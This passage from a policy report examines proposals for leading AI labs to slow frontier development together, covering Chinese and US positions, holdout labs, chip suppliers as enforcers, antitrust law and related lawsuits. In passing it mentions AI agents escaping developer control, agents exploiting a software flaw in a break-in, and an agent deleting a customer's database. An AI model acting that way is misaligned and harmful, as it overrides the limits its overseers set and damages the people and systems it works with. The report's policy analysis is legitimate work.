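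Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a lab in allied Canada, similarly objected that a few powerful labs in one country would set the standards and decide how fast the technology should advance. The Paris call, which Cohere signed, partly addresses this objection because several governments and companies from outside the US took part.

Official Chinese statements were less hostile than the newspapers, but none endorsed a slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In an updated safety framework published the same day, China warned that AI was showing a tendency toward recursive self-improvement and might develop beyond human control. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the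 risks but differ in how they frame and prioritize them.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington later that month. Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government's announcement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions any limit on development.

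Chinese advisers were still rejecting a slowdown in December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back.

China has slowed its own companies before. In 2023 they held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules on generative AI and worked through the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Most of the tests that followed concern political and social content, but Sheehan thinks China could use the same system against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Regulators' response to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos may show whether it will. If they held such a model back for their own reasons, Chinese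 labs would release models more slowly without any agreement with the US, though their research could continue.

### Holdouts at home and new entrants

An American lab that stayed out of the agreement could catch up faster than a Chinese one because it can legally buy the best chips. Meta is the most obvious candidate, since Mark Zuckerberg rejected coordinated pacing. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, although much of it ran advertising and content feeds. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the White House accord, also have large numbers of chips.

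Even an agreement among all five leading labs would leave about half or more of the world's AI compute outside it. With the efficiency assumed earlier in this report, a newcomer could match Grok 4's training run in three months using about 260,000 H100-equivalents, which was around 2% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. A run ten times as large would have needed 16% to 21%.

Access to that many chips would not be enough to reach the frontier. Final training runs use a minority of a lab's R&D compute, so a newcomer would also need chips for experiments and researchers who knew what to try. Copying the leaders' methods would reduce both requirements. The longer the leaders paused, the more of their methods would leak and the easier it would become to catch up.

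The leaders could also help holdouts by accident. If they responded to a limit by giving up rented chips, another lab could rent those chips and use them for training. Labs that kept the chips and used them to serve more customers would avoid this.

Some proposals would restrict only the largest developers. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones. This partly answers the complaint that big labs want to shut out competition. But a smaller lab has to come under the same rules once it approaches the frontier, or the limit will only change which company is in front.

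### Chip makers and cloud companies as enforcers

Few companies can supply the chips for a frontier lab, so suppliers could pressure a holdout. A cloud company could require any customer renting more than a certain amount of compute to admit evaluators and respect the agreed limits. OpenAI and Anthropic would be easy to reach this way because they rent nearly all their compute.

The method would work less well on labs that own their chips. Meta rents some capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, but it could keep training on its own machines. A chip maker could only refuse to sell it more chips. But if the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a lab that gets no new chips will see its share of the total fall by more than 60% within a year.

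Suppliers lose less money by refusing a customer when demand for compute is strong. During a shortage, another customer will take the chips, probably at the same price. Amazon has said it won't be able to meet demand this year or next. Suppliers would be most tempted to make exceptions in a glut, when turning away a large customer means leaving chips unsold or idle.

Suppliers also have conflicting interests. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models, and they could use safety conditions to weaken a competitor. Nvidia would be the most powerful enforcer, but its chief executive opposes new AI regulation. If Nvidia refused to sell to a lab outside the agreement, that lab could try to get Google's or Amazon's chips instead, so one willing supplier could undermine the others' refusal.

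A government could solve that problem by writing the conditions into law, as the US already does with chip exports. American rules would cover most of the world's supply of advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers. They would have little effect on models people had already downloaded, because running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

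## Whether competing labs may lawfully agree to slow down, and whether they should

Until a government sets limits by law, labs that want a common limit have to agree on one themselves, which could be illegal in the United States. They can probably warn each other about security flaws and run the same safety tests. But an agreement to cap training closely resembles the deals that courts strike down regardless of the companies' reasons for making them.

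### Two tests for agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits "every" contract or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would outlaw all business contracts, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two tests.

Agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se, meaning they are illegal whatever the rivals' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which means studying the industry and weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

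Both tests require an agreement. A lab that slows down alone doesn't violate section 1, and neither do rivals that each decide independently to do the same. Felstead points out that if labs do make an illegal agreement, private plaintiffs can collect three times their damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

### The engineers' safety defense

The leading case on whether safety can justify an agreement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred its 69,000 members from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price bidding would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public.

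The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need one. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and Congress has already decided that competition is good. The justices called the society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They added that defective cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law. An industry that wants an exemption has to ask Congress, which has granted exemptions to farm cooperatives, insurers and others.

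AI labs could try to argue that their situation differs from the engineers'. The Court assumed that buyers who can choose between sellers will end up with safer products, but a customer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT can't protect strangers from an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason. The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because engineering failures also endanger third parties, such as people killed in a bridge collapse who never hired the engineer.

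The engineers also claimed that their rule affected only the timing of competition, since a client could still bargain after choosing an engineer. The Court replied that bargaining with one seller is no substitute for competition between several. Labs that agreed on a delay would have a better version of this argument, because they would still compete once the delay ended. But customers would have to wait longer for better models.

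The opinion leaves some room for safety measures. In a footnote, the Court mentions that judges have upheld marketing restrictions related to a product's safety if they had no anticompetitive effect and supported the seller's main purpose of protecting the public. The rule of reason has long allowed restraints that support a legitimate deal. In 1711, an English court upheld a bakery seller's promise not to compete with the buyer nearby for a limited time, because such promises made businesses easier to sell. That justification would not cover two bakers who simply agreed to bake less bread.

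### Four kinds of cooperation

The table applies these principles to four steps the labs might take together. The ratings are rough because courts have not yet settled how the law applies to any of these steps.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason | What would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing security flaws | Low | Technical warnings don't limit what anybody sells | Leaving out prices, costs and release plans |
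| Common tests | Low to moderate | Each lab still decides what to do, but results can reveal its plans | A neutral tester that gives each lab only its own results |
| Joint condition for release | High | Labs promise to hold back products | Each lab deciding separately whether to adopt the condition |
| Cap on training | Highest | Labs promise to develop less | A law that requires the cap |

Labs have the strongest legal protection when they share information about vulnerabilities. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI could have told Anthropic which software flaw its agents had used and how to fix it, but disclosing when it planned to resume training would have been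 legally riskier.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of threat information for cybersecurity purposes from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers relevant AI safety research, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. The original act was temporary, so labs that rely on it have to check that it is still in force.

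Shared tests are a little riskier because they can reveal what a rival is about to release. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that choice. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for joint research, including the testing of prototypes. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount. But it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

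That exclusion matters if labs jointly set a condition for releasing models. Suppose the leading labs promise not to release any model that can break into well-defended computer systems until it passes an agreed safety check. The labs could defend the condition as a narrow product-safety measure, but it would also keep products off the market. Holland & Knight, a law firm, contrasts a promise to slow down together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timeline. A court would view the research agreement much more favorably.

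Felstead reaches similar conclusions about the coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Purely voluntary pauses raise little concern, while a formal agreement to pause is the riskiest version. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. A pause needs notifications, inspections and penalties to work, but those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement.

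A cap on training comes closest to a bare limit on output. The labs' best defense may be that a cap limits an input rather than sales. During a compute shortage, they could use the freed chips to serve waiting customers, so they might sell more tokens. But those tokens would come from older models, and labs compete largely by releasing better ones. Holland & Knight warns that a court could also treat limits on the quality or pace of production as limits on output. Even if the labs persuaded a court to use the rule of reason, they would still face the same problem as the engineers, because safety alone doesn't count as a benefit to competition.

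### What guidance or a waiver would protect

The word "waiver" can refer to several kinds of protection, and they would stop different lawsuits.

| Protection | Who grants it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC | Tells particular companies how the agency views their plan |
| Guidelines | Both agencies | Explain which kinds of cooperation they are unlikely to challenge |
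| Exemption | Congress | Can block private suits as well as federal ones |
| Legal duty to slow down | Congress | Makes labs follow a law instead of an agreement with each other |

The agencies can decide only what they will challenge. Courts may find their guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq, but private plaintiffs can still sue. A business review would therefore help most with low-risk cooperation, where a lawsuit would probably fail anyway, and much less with a cap on training, where the labs most need protection. President Trump's endorsement of the White House accord doesn't protect them from such suits either, because only Congress can create an antitrust exemption.

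There has been no general guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued nothing by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. One submission, from the International Center for Law & Economics, suggested a market-share threshold of 25% for research collaborations. Any agreement that included all the leading labs would probably exceed it.

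In September, Dario Amodei asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not necessarily let labs promise to slow down. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7 AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

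Felstead proposes a middle course in which Congress would amend the research act to permit limits on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would be public, the limits would expire, and outsiders could review them. This would let labs react to an emergency, but it would not easily support a slowdown lasting years.

An American exemption would also not protect the labs in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements, including those that limit production or technical development. It makes an exception for an agreement that improves production or promotes progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains. European guidance is favorable to joint research between companies with complementary skills, as Felstead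 notes, but a joint promise to do less research would be harder to defend.

### What officials have said

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the labs' motives. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said on September 15, meaning that the labs want rules to protect them from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, wrote that existing laws cover dangerous and defective products and contain no exemption for AI.

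The Justice Department has been more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said on September 17 that anybody at a frontier lab who wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting". He was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. The industry wanted an exemption, but no lab had asked for a meeting by then, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The division may soon have a new head, since Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

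Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He was defending cooperation such as threat sharing, and he also said that companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. His remark is therefore compatible with the concerns of the lawyers who worry about pacing, and it is not an assurance that a cap on training would be legal.

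In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view among a panel of antitrust experts was that there should be guidance but no exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and feared that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses. A minority was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

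### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

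The plaintiffs' main evidence is public and consists of Amodei's essay and the same-day replies from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. The plaintiffs also claim that talks began months earlier and cite the staff statement from July, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

This evidence shows the leaders shared an opinion, which is legal, but it doesn't show that they promised each other anything. The staff statement may even help the defense, since its request for government help suggests the labs had no agreement in July. Private discussions could matter more. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. If those talks covered release dates or the pace of training, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

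They would also have to show harm, which would be difficult because all three of those labs released major models in the following two months. Suppose they succeeded, and a jury decided that an illegal slowdown had made the service worth 10% less to 20 million subscribers who each paid $20 a month for a year. The harm would be $480 million, and the labs would owe $1.44 billion after the court tripled the damages. The leading labs could afford that, but a judgment might also encourage their business customers to sue.

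The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to split off the claims against it and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs objected (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether the labs made an illegal agreement.

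Other plaintiffs want a court to make the labs slow down. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the nonprofits asked for a halt to new models until safety measures catch up. The two suits don't require the labs to do contradictory things, since a lab could avoid both problems by holding back on its own.

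### Would the leading labs write rules against their rivals?

Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies share the FTC's objection that safety rules would protect the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse".

Rules can favor big companies even if nobody intends them to. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $50 million a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Labs that help choose the tests can also pick ones that suit their own models. Security cooperation can also give members an advantage over outsiders. For example, companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing got exclusive access to an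 early version of Mythos to search critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities.

A cap on only the leading labs would help newcomers catch up rather than create the moat Ferguson describes, but it could still work like a cartel. A joint cut in research would cost the leading labs less than holding back alone, and it might be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Google's part ownership of Anthropic, a competitor, adds to the suspicion.

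The labs reply that they want narrow permission and government involvement. Lehane argues that rivals in other industries, such as aviation, have long helped each other with safety. The comparison is a good defense of sharing information about accidents, but not of agreeing to slow down, since airlines that share such information don't also agree to fly fewer planes. Amodei's aim of favoring smaller companies is a better reply, but only until one of those companies nears the frontier and has to follow rules that its rivals wrote.

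The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting the labs set thresholds by themselves, but a weaker argument against having thresholds. An agency or an independent body could choose them, publish its reasons and let smaller developers appeal. The three labs' planned Standards Authority would need this independence to be credible, especially since it would begin without federal oversight.

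### Should each company answer for its own products?

Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang reject the idea that the industry needs common rules. Zuckerberg thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Huang calls AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). He also said companies must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them, so he accepts restraint by individual companies.

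The subscribers make a similar argument in their lawsuit. They accept that safety may require slower development, but say that Amodei's plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A company that can point to an industry standard may feel less responsible for what its own model does. Common standards can also lead every lab to miss the same risks.

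Individual responsibility works fairly well for ordinary defects. A lab whose agent deletes a customer's database can lose the customer and have to pay for the damage. The labs reply that competition puts a cautious lab at a disadvantage before any accident happens.

Liability also deters too little when the possible disaster is very large. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $40 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $400 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 trillion, so its expected loss is only $20 billion. It bears a twentieth of the risk it creates, even if the courts work perfectly. Requiring insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay, and nobody can pay compensation after a disaster that kills everyone.

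Zuckerberg and Huang could answer that such disasters are too unlikely to justify collective limits. Individual responsibility doesn't resolve that disagreement about the size of the danger. Both men also have a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the leaders who disagree with them. Slower development could reduce Nvidia's chip sales, while Meta is behind the leading labs and may need to move faster than they do.

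### Should limits come only from public law?

Another objection is that, although the industry needs limits, companies have no right to set them. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, says AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies control its safety. His clients don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

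Public law can also bind Meta and new companies that never signed an agreement, and courts can enforce it. Felstead considers a statute that requires labs to stop at specified capability levels the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) also prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases brought after the damage is done, though their broader concern is the power of a few AI companies.

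The labs mostly agree that they want legislation. Amodei has outlined a law, Hassabis has proposed a standards body with US backing, and Lehane has called for a federal regulator. They disagree with the objection about what to do first. Altman doesn't want to wait for Congress before starting. If AI keeps improving as fast as it did in 2026, a law that takes two years to pass could come too late for the models it was meant to govern.

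That is a good argument for testing, incident sharing and voluntary restraint by individual labs, none of which needs a new law. It is a much weaker argument for a private cap on training. Such a cap would carry the greatest legal risk, leave out companies that refused to join, and give a few executives control over a decision that affects everyone. An exemption from Congress could remove the legal risk but would not solve the other two problems.

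Legislation could still produce bad rules, since the same companies would lobby over every threshold. But legislators have to vote in public, and voters can replace them. The prospects for a law also improved in November, when Democrats who had called for AI regulation won control of Congress. Trump has become more open to safeguards since September, when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. But a bill limiting the speed of development would still need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.
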